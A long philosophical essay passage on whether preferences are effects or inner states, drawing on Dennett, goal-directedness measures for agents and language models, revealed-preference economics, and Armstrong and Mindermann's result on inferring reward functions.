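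However, "selection wants organisms that reproduce well" also makes some bad predictions. In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. A planner who wanted better eyes would put up with a few generations of worse ones to rewire them. Selection can't do this, because it favours variants that do better now. "Variants that leave more offspring become more common" is just as short and is compatible with both the resistance and the blind spot. So evolution has a preference at most in a very short-sighted sense, and the goal-free description seems better.

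### A predictor who knows all the physics

Yudkowsky conceded that a powerful enough mind could model people without mentioning what they want. Suppose such a predictor knows the position and velocity of every atom in Nora and the café. If preferences exist only where someone needs to mention them, Nora has a preference when the waiter predicts her behavior but not when this predictor does.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He illustrates this with pictures of 900 black and white dots. A program printed each picture in ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and added random errors, more in some pictures than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a picture has only a few errors, stating the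 rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. The list gets longer as the errors increase, and in the noisiest picture stating the rule saves no bits.

So the stripes are still there even if someone chooses to send all 900 dots. Similarly, the predictor's physical description of Nora needs six numbers for each atom, or more than 10²⁸ in total, while "she prefers tea to coffee" is a much shorter way to predict which drink she will end up with in many different cafés. That shorter description exists even if the predictor never uses it.

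Under Dennett's test, Nora still has a preference, but so does the rock. A goal description only has to improve on the dot-by-dot description, and "it wants to stay here" is much shorter than a list of the rock's positions. To exclude the rock, we have to compare the goal description with the best goal-free one, as Yudkowsky does. The result then depends on what we are trying to predict. If we want the path of every atom, the predictor's description already implies which drink Nora orders, so adding her preference doesn't shorten it. If we only want to know which drink she orders, using her preference makes the description far shorter. Two people who ask the same question should still get the same answer.

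### Do preferences depend on the observer?

Dennett calls his position "mild realism" and places it between Donald Davidson's firmer realism about beliefs and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and the comparison presumably applies to desires too. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that physicists have good reason to take seriously. Dennett contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but which physicists have no reason to take seriously. One critic replied that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett says the optimistic assessment is that these criticisms cancel out.

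He still gives observers a role, because he thinks a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. But he also says that creatures with different senses or interests might notice patterns that we can't, and that these patterns would have been there all along.

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for this purpose, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs and desires relate to more physical levels. This seems fair. A short description shows some regularity in Nora's behaviour, but a habit would also make it regular.

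Abel and colleagues go further and argue that there is no fact about whether something is an agent until we choose a reference frame. This involves choices they consider arbitrary about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use when we ask whether it causes its own actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

Something can depend on a frame and still be objective, though. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the ground, and both answers are objective. But physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, and Abel and colleagues don't yet have such a rule for agency. They do suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain.

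A similar issue is that a description's length depends on its language. "Takes the shortest route to" might take 40 bits in one language and 15 in another. But the message can always include a translation manual, and the manual's length stays the same however long the record of behaviour gets. If a goal keeps saving bits as the record grows, people who use different languages will eventually agree about it, though they may never agree about the thermostat.

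### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, then calculated whether describing the triangle as a device or as an agent better explained its path.

The method first takes every device of a certain simple kind. Such a device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which could be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ devices without counting those that sometimes make mistakes. The method works out how probable the path is on average across these devices. Then it does the same for agents, each of which wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Finally, it starts with equal odds and applies Bayes' rule:

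P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

This is closely related to message length, because a path with probability 1 in 2ⁿ takes n bits to describe. The table gives some of the results in bits, alongside the number of bits needed to list every move at 2 bits each.

| Path | List of moves | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 50 | 26 | 54 | Device, almost certainly |
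| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 132 | 121 | 104 | Agent, almost certainly |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 200 | 204 | 208 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

A gap of 17 bits, as for the blue balloon, means odds of about 100,000 to 1. The triangle counts as an agent even though it took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, so the method allows for incompetence. However, the method has to choose between "agent" and "device" even when neither fits. Neither description of the random path is shorter than the plain list of moves, so there is no pattern to find, but the method still gives "device" a fairly high probability.

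The verdicts also depend on which agents the method considers. In one path, the triangle sets off towards the magenta balloon and then changes course for the green one. Describing this path takes 133 bits if the triangle is treated as an agent that can't switch goals and 93 if it is treated as a device, so it looks like a device. If agents can switch goals, the agent description takes only 44 bits, and the triangle looks like an agent. The method also considered only balloons as goals, so it left out agents whose goal was to move in circles.

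Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a subjective probability. They also discuss a version that penalises descriptions for their computation time. If that version doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, everything may look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty for agents. It is hard to see what would make any particular size of penalty correct for a thermostat.

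### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it scores goal-directedness instead of choosing between two categories. Its main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves one way or the other.

1. Draw a causal model of the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese.
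2. Choose a utility function to test, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This covers clumsy mice as well as perfect ones, and assumes as little as possible about how they move.
4. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better it does than guessing at random.

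Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model does the same, so using natural logarithms the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could make such scores negative.

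The measure handles trivial utility functions well. If every outcome has the same utility, the utility function predicts behaviour no better than random guessing, so every system scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. It is harder to exclude a function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does. If the utility can depend on the system's own actions, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, but somebody has to choose those variables.

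In tests on simulated agents in a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge, the measure's score fell as the agents made more random moves. It also fell for a perfect agent when the goal region became larger, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

But the measure compares a system with chance, not with a mechanical description as the original reply did. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating gets the maximum score. So does a heater with its switch jammed on, if we test the goal "as hot as possible", because heating is always the best choice for that goal, even though "the switch is stuck" would be a better explanation. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the score reflects only the circumstances in which we observe the system. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals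 from spurious ones.

The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. The measure also assumes that only the mouse makes decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that wants the same cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The causal model then contains a loop, and the number of steps needed to solve the problem with game theory grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

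### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2025) compares what a system does with the best it could do. A system scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it performs no better than chance. A system that can't measure blocks accurately will build a poor tower, but it can still score highly by doing its best. The method works only if we already know which task to test.

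In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a language model moved through a grid to a goal square, and also examined its internals. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start with the goal. It also fetched a key reliably when it needed one to open a door. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from these moves alone whether the model had a preference for keys or was confused.

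Arghal and colleagues then trained separate classifiers to read the model's internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves mostly fitted this map. This is evidence about how the model was steering, which the moves alone don't provide. Results like this may not carry over to other systems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, perhaps because many different arrangements of weights can do the same task.

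A rival approach from biology doesn't rely on targets set from outside the system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-sustaining system to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to survive. This excludes the thermostat, which doesn't need a room at 20 degrees to keep existing. But it would be too narrow as an account of human preferences, because Nora would survive if she drank coffee instead, and some people prefer to die for a cause.

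### Two animats with the same score

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) argues that we can't infer that a system has goals of its own from behaviour that looks goal-directed. The animats are simulated animals, each with a "brain" of at most eight simple elements: two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. They have to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid falling blocks of size 3. In each of 50 separate populations, the more successful animats reproduced, with mutations, for 60,000 generations.

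Thirteen of the populations produced animats that never made a mistake. In six, the brains had feedback connections, so some elements could influence each other. In the other seven, signals ran only forward from the sensors to the motors. "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both kinds equally well.

Albantakis argues that only the brains with feedback contain anything that could have a goal of its own. Her argument relies on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that uses a measure called Φ for how much the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. Φ is always zero for a system whose signals only run forward. Albantakis says that such a system is just a cascade of switches and that any boundary we draw around it is arbitrary. She doesn't claim that the animats with feedback have goals, and she thinks they are still a long way from agents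 with intentions.

The theory is controversial, and people who reject it have little reason to think that feedback determines whether an animat has a goal. But even if the theory is wrong, very different mechanisms can produce the same successful behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises definitions based on what a system can do on similar grounds. If we infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour becomes the mark of agency, even though it can mislead us about what is going on inside.

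A defender of the definition by effects could accept all this and say that both kinds of animat have the same goal, because they steer towards the same result. But she should specify whether that result is catching food or catching small blocks. The experimenters rewarded animats for catching food, which happened to come in blocks of size 1. If they had suddenly made the large blocks food instead, an animat with a fixed brain and no way to detect the change would have kept catching the small ones.

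## Is a preference the effect or the inner state that produces it?

The animats with feedback in their brains caught the same blocks as the animats without it. If a preference is a tendency to bring something about, both kinds had the same preference, but if it is the inner state that produces that tendency, their preferences may have differed.

The main disagreement in the 2013 debate was over the same question. The participant who proposed defining preferences by their effects treated "preference" as shorthand for the effects a system tends to have on its surroundings. The participant who brought up earthquakes thought that a preference is an internal state, that effects are only evidence of it, and that an observer can be wrong about it.

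### Blue paint and a missing sun

The objector's first example was a pair of machines that both paint everything blue. When someone adds a button that makes everything look blue to people, the first machine presses it and stops painting, while the second keeps painting. Suppose that across many other changes, the first machine always does whatever makes the most things look blue to people, and the second always paints.

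The objector was willing to say that the first machine has a goal, because it adjusts its actions flexibly, but did not know whether the second wants anything or simply paints. The objector also thought that if goals are just effects, the first machine's goal must have changed from painting things to pressing buttons. The proposer replied that only the means had changed.

That seems a good answer, but it depends on what happens once the button exists. If nobody ever builds one, the two machines paint the same things blue and their actual effects never differ. The proposer can still say that they have different goals, but only by counting effects that they *would* have had. And if one machine would press the button and the other wouldn't, some difference in how they are built must explain why.

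The proposer first raised the example of the missing sun. Suppose a machine builds a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell that surrounds a star and collects its energy. We could say the machine prefers to surround the Sun, or that it prefers to surround the Sun if there is one. The proposer thought the choice between these descriptions was a choice about how to model the machine. The Sun exists, so we can treat it as a fixed background condition, or even count it as part of the machine.

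The objector replied that we could put the machine somewhere with no sun and watch what it does. It should try to make a sun if it simply prefers a surrounded sun, but not if its preference is conditional on a sun already existing. What it does won't depend on how we chose to describe it.

I think the objector has the better argument here, though the test is less conclusive than it looks. A machine that doesn't make a sun may want one but be unable to make it, or may believe that the Sun has only gone behind a cloud. A machine that does make one may only want warmth. The objector accepted a general version of this problem: we can infer a system's preferences from its effects if we assume that it is competent, or its competence if we assume its preferences.

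Both tests concern what a machine would do, so a defender of the definition by effects can accept the results as long as she counts dispositions. She already had a reason to count them from the example of the search for the Holy Grail. She has more trouble with preferences that conflict. The objector offered "paint everything red and paint everything blue" as an example of an incoherent goal. The proposer replied that it isn't a goal at all, because no such state of the world can exist. But people do seem to want incompatible things, such as staying at a party and being asleep by ten. This is easy to understand if preferences are inner states, because a person can have two states that push them toward different actions.

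The proposer also warned against confusing a system's preferences with its description of them. Someone can sincerely tell herself that she prefers salad, yet order chips every time. The objector agreed that the two can differ, but pointed out that some systems use the description to correct themselves. If a machine detects that its goals have drifted and restores them, its description of those goals is partly causing its behaviour.

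### Samuelson's shopper

Economists had a similar argument much earlier. By the 1930s they had mostly replaced pleasure with preference rankings, but nobody could observe a ranking either. In 1938 Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and starting from choices alone. He needed only one restriction, that a shopper who picks one batch of goods when she could afford another doesn't pick the other when she could afford the first. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference.

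Suppose tea costs 1 dollar, coffee costs 2, and Nora has 10 dollars a week for drinks. She buys six teas and two coffees, although two teas and four coffees would also have cost 10 dollars. The next week coffee costs 3 dollars and she has 14 to spend. If she now buys two teas and four coffees, she violates the axiom, because six teas and two coffees would have cost only 12.

Samuelson used this restriction to derive much of the standard theory of how demand responds to prices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger restriction gives the rest. None of this requires anyone to know what goes on in Nora's head, which is why people associate it with behaviourism about preferences, the view that "Nora prefers tea" only redescribes her choices. (Historians disagree about whether Samuelson was ever really a behaviourist.)

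Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real inner states that cause behaviour. They point out that "revealed preference" covers both the claim that choices are the only evidence economists may use and the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices. An economist can accept the first and reject the second, just as a palaeontologist can work only from fossils without thinking that fossils are all she studies.

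Their positive argument starts from how other sciences work. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories need them, although nobody sees one directly. The best theories of economic decisions likewise need something that plays the role of a preference and combines with beliefs to produce a choice. If economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally treat preferences as real too. And because preferences motivate an agent's actions, which is a mark of a mental state, they are presumably mental states.

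According to Dietrich and List, the only alternative is to doubt the economic theories themselves, which they expect few economists to want to do. I'm less sure. An economist might think that a theory predicts markets well because individual quirks cancel out, and admit without embarrassment that it may not describe what happens in any one shopper.

Their other argument uses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who, like Erna, is polite. He likes big apples, but when offered a large, a medium and a small one, he takes the medium one. If the large one is gone, he takes the small one. Perhaps he ranks each apple together with the selection it came from, or perhaps he wants the biggest apple but follows a rule against taking it. Both explanations fit what he does at the table, so a strict behaviourist has to treat them as the same explanation in different words. But they involve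 different thoughts, and may lead us to expect different answers if we ask him, or different behaviour elsewhere.

### Pizza, committees and hermit crabs

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, rejects both answers. He objects to behaviourism because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so people with opposite preferences can make the same choice. In his example, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, thinks both are open, and also goes there.

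Samuelson's theory avoided this problem by assuming that shoppers know all about the goods on offer. Without that assumption, we need to know what Tony believes before we can infer what he prefers. A behaviourist could try to define his beliefs by his behaviour too, but we would already need to know his preferences to infer his beliefs from his behaviour.

Guala takes a preference to be a disposition to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, including the person's beliefs. We can know about a disposition without knowing its causal basis, which is whatever connects the circumstances to the action. For example, people knew that salt dissolves in water long before chemists could explain why. The causal basis can also vary from one occasion to the next.

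Suppose Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and has since refused pepperoni three times. The first time, his stomach turned. The second time, he felt fine but remembered being ill and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking. Tony had the same preference each time, but it had a different causal basis.

The causal basis doesn't have to be psychological. Someone comparing three cars on comfort, speed and price might save effort by taking them two at a time and picking whichever wins on more of these features. A university committee might have three members who each rank the candidates for a job, and rules that require a majority vote on each pair.

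| | Car buyer | Hiring committee |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | Comfort: X, Y, Z | Member 1: Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Second ranking | Speed: Z, X, Y | Member 2: Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Third ranking | Price: Y, Z, X | Member 3: Jones, Brown, Smith |
| Result | X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X | Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, Brown beats Smith |

The car buyer and the committee both end up with circular preferences. The buyer's come from a mental shortcut, so we might break the circle by presenting the cars differently. The committee's come from its voting rules and would remain even if every member reasoned perfectly. Economists also apply the theory of choice to households, and biologists apply similar ideas to animals. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for instance, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one.

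Guala concludes that preferences are real and explain behaviour, but that we shouldn't identify them with mental states in general. He summarises this as "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Dietrich and List could accept nearly all of this, because for them a state counts as mental if it plays the right role, whatever it is made of. Guala thinks this stretches "mental" beyond anything a single science of the mind could explain. For a person like Nora, though, both accounts imply that her preference is more than her choices and that something in her psychology underlies it.

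### A recent defence of revealed preference

In 2021 the philosopher Johanna Thoma defended the behavioural interpretation. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because coffee would make her more nervous before an important meeting. To give her a consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options in more detail, as "coffee on a quiet day" or "tea before an important meeting". But on the quiet day the woman probably thought only about the taste. Thoma argues that people rarely form attitudes towards options this detailed before they choose. If so, the preferences in economic models are not conscious judgements that people act on, and it is simpler to treat them as summaries of patterns in choice. This also lets economists apply their theory widely without taking sides in disputes about psychology.

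Thoma still gives beliefs a role in how the options are described. She argues that an economist should describe them in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs, and should mention any feature that would change the chooser's decision if she thought it was present or absent. So if Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, we don't conclude that he prefers wasabi.

A critic can reply that the rule about features reintroduces the motives it was supposed to avoid, since meetings make a difference to the woman's choice of drink because she wants to stay calm. Thoma could answer that we can discover which features matter by watching her choices, without asking why they matter. That is a reasonable method, but suppose we have only watched her on quiet days. "She prefers coffee to tea, whatever the day" fits every choice on record, yet it is wrong because she would order tea before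 a meeting. A behaviourist who wants to call it wrong has to count choices she hasn't made, and something about her must then make claims about those choices true. It could be a whole mechanism, most of which she never notices, that responds to taste on some days and to nerves on others, rather than a conscious judgement.

We can also separate a choice from what lies behind it by interfering with each. Someone who prefers coffee to tea will normally prefer a coin toss that might win her a coffee to one that might win her a tea. If a waiter jogs her elbow and her hand lands on the tea, she will still prefer the coin toss for coffee. If an illness puts her off coffee, both preferences change. So picking coffee doesn't cause her to pick the coin toss for coffee, and something else causes both. A behaviourist who replies that a jogged elbow isn't a choice has to explain what makes a movement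 a choice, which is hard to do without mentioning what the person wanted.

### Fred's diamond

Beliefs cause the same problem for defining preferences by their effects. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. The effect of his choice is that he gets an empty box, even though he wanted the diamond.

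Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known it held the diamond. This correction to Fred's knowledge is so small that we make it without noticing. Larger corrections are harder to justify. Yudkowsky also asks how Fred, who comes from a remote people who have never heard of artificial intelligence, would want someone to design an AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and might come to reject most of what he now believes. It is unclear how much the resulting preference would still be Fred's.

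Yudkowsky identifies what Fred wants by changing Fred's beliefs to fit the world. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, from his 1984 book *Inquiry*, leaves those beliefs as they are. To desire something, on this definition, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Fred believes that the diamond is in box A. If that were true, taking box A would get him a diamond, so he wants a diamond.

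Yudkowsky's correction and Stalnaker's definition can give different results. Suppose Nora wants a sausage, but would lose her appetite if she knew how the butcher made it. She wants the sausage on Stalnaker's definition, but not after Yudkowsky's correction. Stalnaker's is the better answer if the question is what she wants now, though Yudkowsky was asking what would help people. Stalnaker's definition also helps with the Grail, because if the searcher's beliefs were true, the Grail would exist and her route would lead to it.

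The definition still has to exclude side effects. If Nora's beliefs are true, ordering tea also leads to a wet teabag on her saucer, which she doesn't want. We have to add, as in the disturbance test, that she would change what she does to get the tea but not to get the teabag. The definition is also circular, because Stalnaker defines belief in terms of desire, as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Fred's choice fits a desire for a diamond and a belief that it is in box A, but it fits equally well with a desire for an empty box and a belief that box A is empty. A defender of the definition has to assign beliefs and desires together, so that they fit many of Fred's choices.

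### The weather watchers

All these definitions connect wanting with acting. Galen Strawson's case for desires without any disposition to act relies on an imaginary species, the weather watchers. They are rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they hope for sunshine or dread a storm. But they can't act and have no disposition to try.

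Weather watchers differ from someone with complete paralysis because they have nothing to repair. A paralysed woman may try to move her arm, and she would reach for a glass if doctors could repair the nerves. Her disposition is intact but blocked, much as packing material can stop a fragile vase from breaking.

We could imagine giving limbs to a creature without them and seeing what it does, but the answer would depend on how we connected them. Suppose it has a lever that brings rain. It will pull the lever if we connect its excitement about rain to the muscles that pull, but not if we connect the same excitement to the muscles that hold the lever still. Neither arrangement seems to reveal a disposition the creature already had.

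A defender of action-based definitions can deny that the watchers are possible, and ask what makes a feeling a hope for sunshine rather than a fear of it. Strawson would presumably answer that sunshine pleases the creature and that it enjoys imagining sunshine. The defender can point out that these are also effects, although they occur inside the creature. If the hope keeps the creature's attention on the clouds and shapes what it imagines next, a definition that counts inner effects can include that hope.

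This would be a large concession for anyone who defines preferences by their effects on the world, because the watcher's feelings never change anything outside it. But the concession depends on an intuition about creatures nobody has met, and people who don't share the intuition have little reason to make it. Every animal we know to have preferences can also act on them. So although the case gives some reason to doubt that acting is part of what wanting is, it gives almost no reason to doubt that human preferences produce action.

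### Can such a state cause anything?

An example in Grüne's *Rational Causes* shows why it is hard to explain an action by its motive without appealing to causes. Hans likes his grandmother, and likes her money even more. Either gives him a good enough reason to visit her, and he has visited for each on different occasions. Suppose he visits her again today, and either motive alone would have been enough to make him go. We then can't tell from his visit, or from what he would have done without one of the motives, whether fondness, money or both moved him today. If there is an answer, it depends on what actually caused the visit, as the philosopher Donald Davidson argued about reasons in general in 1963.

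This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Guala does, that many different physical states can underlie the same preference. Jaegwon Kim argued that a state of this kind would add nothing to what the underlying physical state already causes. His exclusion argument applies to Nora's tea as follows.

1. When Nora prefers tea, some state of her brain realises the preference. Call this state N.
2. N, together with other physical conditions, is enough to move her arm towards the cup.
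3. The preference is not identical to N, because a different brain state could have realised it.
4. As in the main argument for naturalism, her movements don't regularly have two separate causes that are each sufficient.
5. So her preference doesn't cause her arm to move.

Kim took the argument as a reason to identify mental states with physical ones, if necessary one kind of creature at a time, because he did not want to conclude that minds have no effects. On his view, human psychology and Martian psychology would be two different sciences. This blocks the argument at step 3, but the same reasoning may also divide mental states within one person. Tony's three refusals of pepperoni involved different processes, so this approach might count his one preference as three.

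Grüne accepts that a brain state, not the preference itself, produces the behaviour. The preference is what Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call a programming property. One of their examples is a sealed flask that cracks when the water inside boils. A particular molecule strikes the glass and breaks it, but the boiling made it more or less certain that some molecule would. The boiling therefore explains why the flask cracked, even though it adds no force to the molecule's. In the same way, Nora's preference makes it likely that she will be in some brain state or other that moves her arm towards the tea.

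David Papineau found this picture hard to believe. If many different physical states can realise a preference, it seems a strange coincidence that they all lead to the same behaviour. Grüne replies that it is no coincidence, because we grouped the states by the behaviour they lead to. This reply works for one kind of behaviour, but a preference for tea leads to many. Nora orders tea, sends back the coffee, and tries the café next door. If we group brain states by the fact that they lead to ordering tea, we still have to explain why the same states also lead to sending back coffee. Learning may be part of the explanation, since a person who gets tea one way can learn other ways. Papineau's question therefore needs an answer, but it doesn't refute the view.

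Whether a preference can explain an action without exerting a force and still be a real cause depends on what causes are. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that a cause makes a difference to its effect. If a few of Nora's neurons had fired slightly differently but she had still preferred tea, she would still have reached for the tea, so that exact pattern of firing made no difference to which cup she picked up. If she had preferred coffee, she would have reached for the coffee. By this standard, her preference is a better candidate for the cause than N is. Someone who thinks a cause has to transfer force or energy will disagree. But nobody in this dispute thinks Nora's arm needs an extra force from outside physics, and we need the difference-making sense of "cause" to explain why she picked up the tea.

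McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) treats wants, preferences and cares as physical things or events, not as ideas or propositions. It follows that pure logic alone cannot produce a want. A machine could deduce "tea is available" and "tea is better than coffee" and still have nothing that moves it towards the tea.

McShea also describes what the physical structure might be. On this account, every goal-directed system has a smaller thing moving within a larger field that directs it. The smaller thing also moves partly on its own, so it can stray and then return, which gives the system its persistence and plasticity. When a bacterium swims towards food, for example, the field is the surrounding chemical gradient. McShea suggests that in a person the field is probably neural, and that it contains whatever mechanism generates behaviour.

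If this is right, "inner state" is a misleading name for what directs the bacterium, because the field is in the water around it. The name suits Nora better, because her field would be inside her head and would move with her. As an account of human wanting, though, this is still a conjecture that doesn't identify the neural field or explain how one field could rank tea above coffee. McShea allows that the containment could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might be able to simulate behaviour driven by wants. But McShea also sees reasons to think that physical containment works better and that machines may need a new kind of hardware.

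## Does behaviour settle what a person prefers?

Whether Nora's preference is a tendency or the brain state behind it, other people mostly have to work it out from what she does. To do this, they need to know something about her beliefs, because people can choose the wrong thing by mistake, as Fred did when he asked for an empty box thinking it held the diamond. They also need to know how good she is at getting what she wants, which is much harder to find out.

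### An apple, a pear and three planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem as it arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what someone wants by watching what she does. They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what she wants more. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. So:

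p(R) = π

An observer can see at most π, and has to infer both p and R from it. This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten.

Suppose someone offers Nora an apple or a pear, and she takes the apple. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for pear | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does whatever earns the most reward | 1 | 0 | Apple |
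| Does whatever earns the least reward | 0 | 1 | Apple |
| Takes apples and ignores reward | Any number | Any number | Apple |

In the first row, Nora wants apples and is good at getting them. In the second, she wants pears and gets the wrong fruit every time. In the third, she takes apples regardless of what she wants, and she may not want anything.

Watching Nora for longer doesn't help. If we hide the apples, she looks for them, and if we charge for them, she pays. But she would do the same if she wanted to avoid apples and always chose the action that served her preferences worst. The disturbance test therefore can't distinguish the first two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Nora's whole policy, π, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. They then prove that every reward function is compatible with π. The proof takes one line, because a planner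 that ignores reward and always outputs π works with any reward function.

Two milder ambiguities were already known. Doubling all the numbers in a reward function makes no difference, as with Nora's ranking of drinks. And if we have seen a competent person in only a few situations, we can learn more about her goals by putting her in others. The ambiguity here can't be ignored or removed by more observation, and guessing wrong has serious consequences. Suppose a helper tries to give Nora what she wants but can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which it will fall short by at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

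### Why simplicity doesn't help

One could object that nobody would believe the second row, because it is contrived. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether we could choose the simplest combination of planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the combination, which is similar to the message-length test for telling agents from devices.

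The first obstacle is that every sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite. Take a sensible pair (p, R) and reverse the sign of every number in R. Then define a new planner, −p, that reverses the signs back before it does anything else:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Two minus signs add only a few bits to the program, so the theory that Nora wants the opposite of everything she appears to want is about as simple as the sensible theory.

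The second obstacle is a group of "degenerate" pairs, which put nearly all the complexity into one half of the explanation:

- The planner outputs π regardless, and the reward is always zero. Nora wants nothing and acts purely from habit.
- The planner takes whatever gives the most reward right now, and the reward function is the kind that gave a rock a goal, with 1 for what Nora does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly rational.
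- The planner takes whatever gives the least reward right now, and the reward is −1 for doing exactly what Nora does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly irrational.

Suppose the shortest program for the sensible pair takes 1,000,000 bits. We can turn it into a program for a degenerate pair by applying the planner to the reward function, which gives π, and then putting π into one of the forms above. If these steps add 200 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits. The same reasoning works whichever pair we start from, so the degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the simplest explanation.

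As with message length, the choice of language matters, and this result assumes a "reasonable" one in which those steps are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. The calculation doesn't show this, and their argument for it is informal. A sensible pair has to specify exactly how biased Nora is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must separate this influence from how much Nora likes chocolate, and do the same for every other good and every other bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so choosing one sensible pair requires information that Nora's behaviour doesn't contain.

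This seems to be the weakest part of the case. It shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but Nora's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain contains something like wants and a way of acting on them, the shortest program for her behaviour might work by computing them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because they would contain that program plus the wrapping. The argument about minus signs would still stand, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

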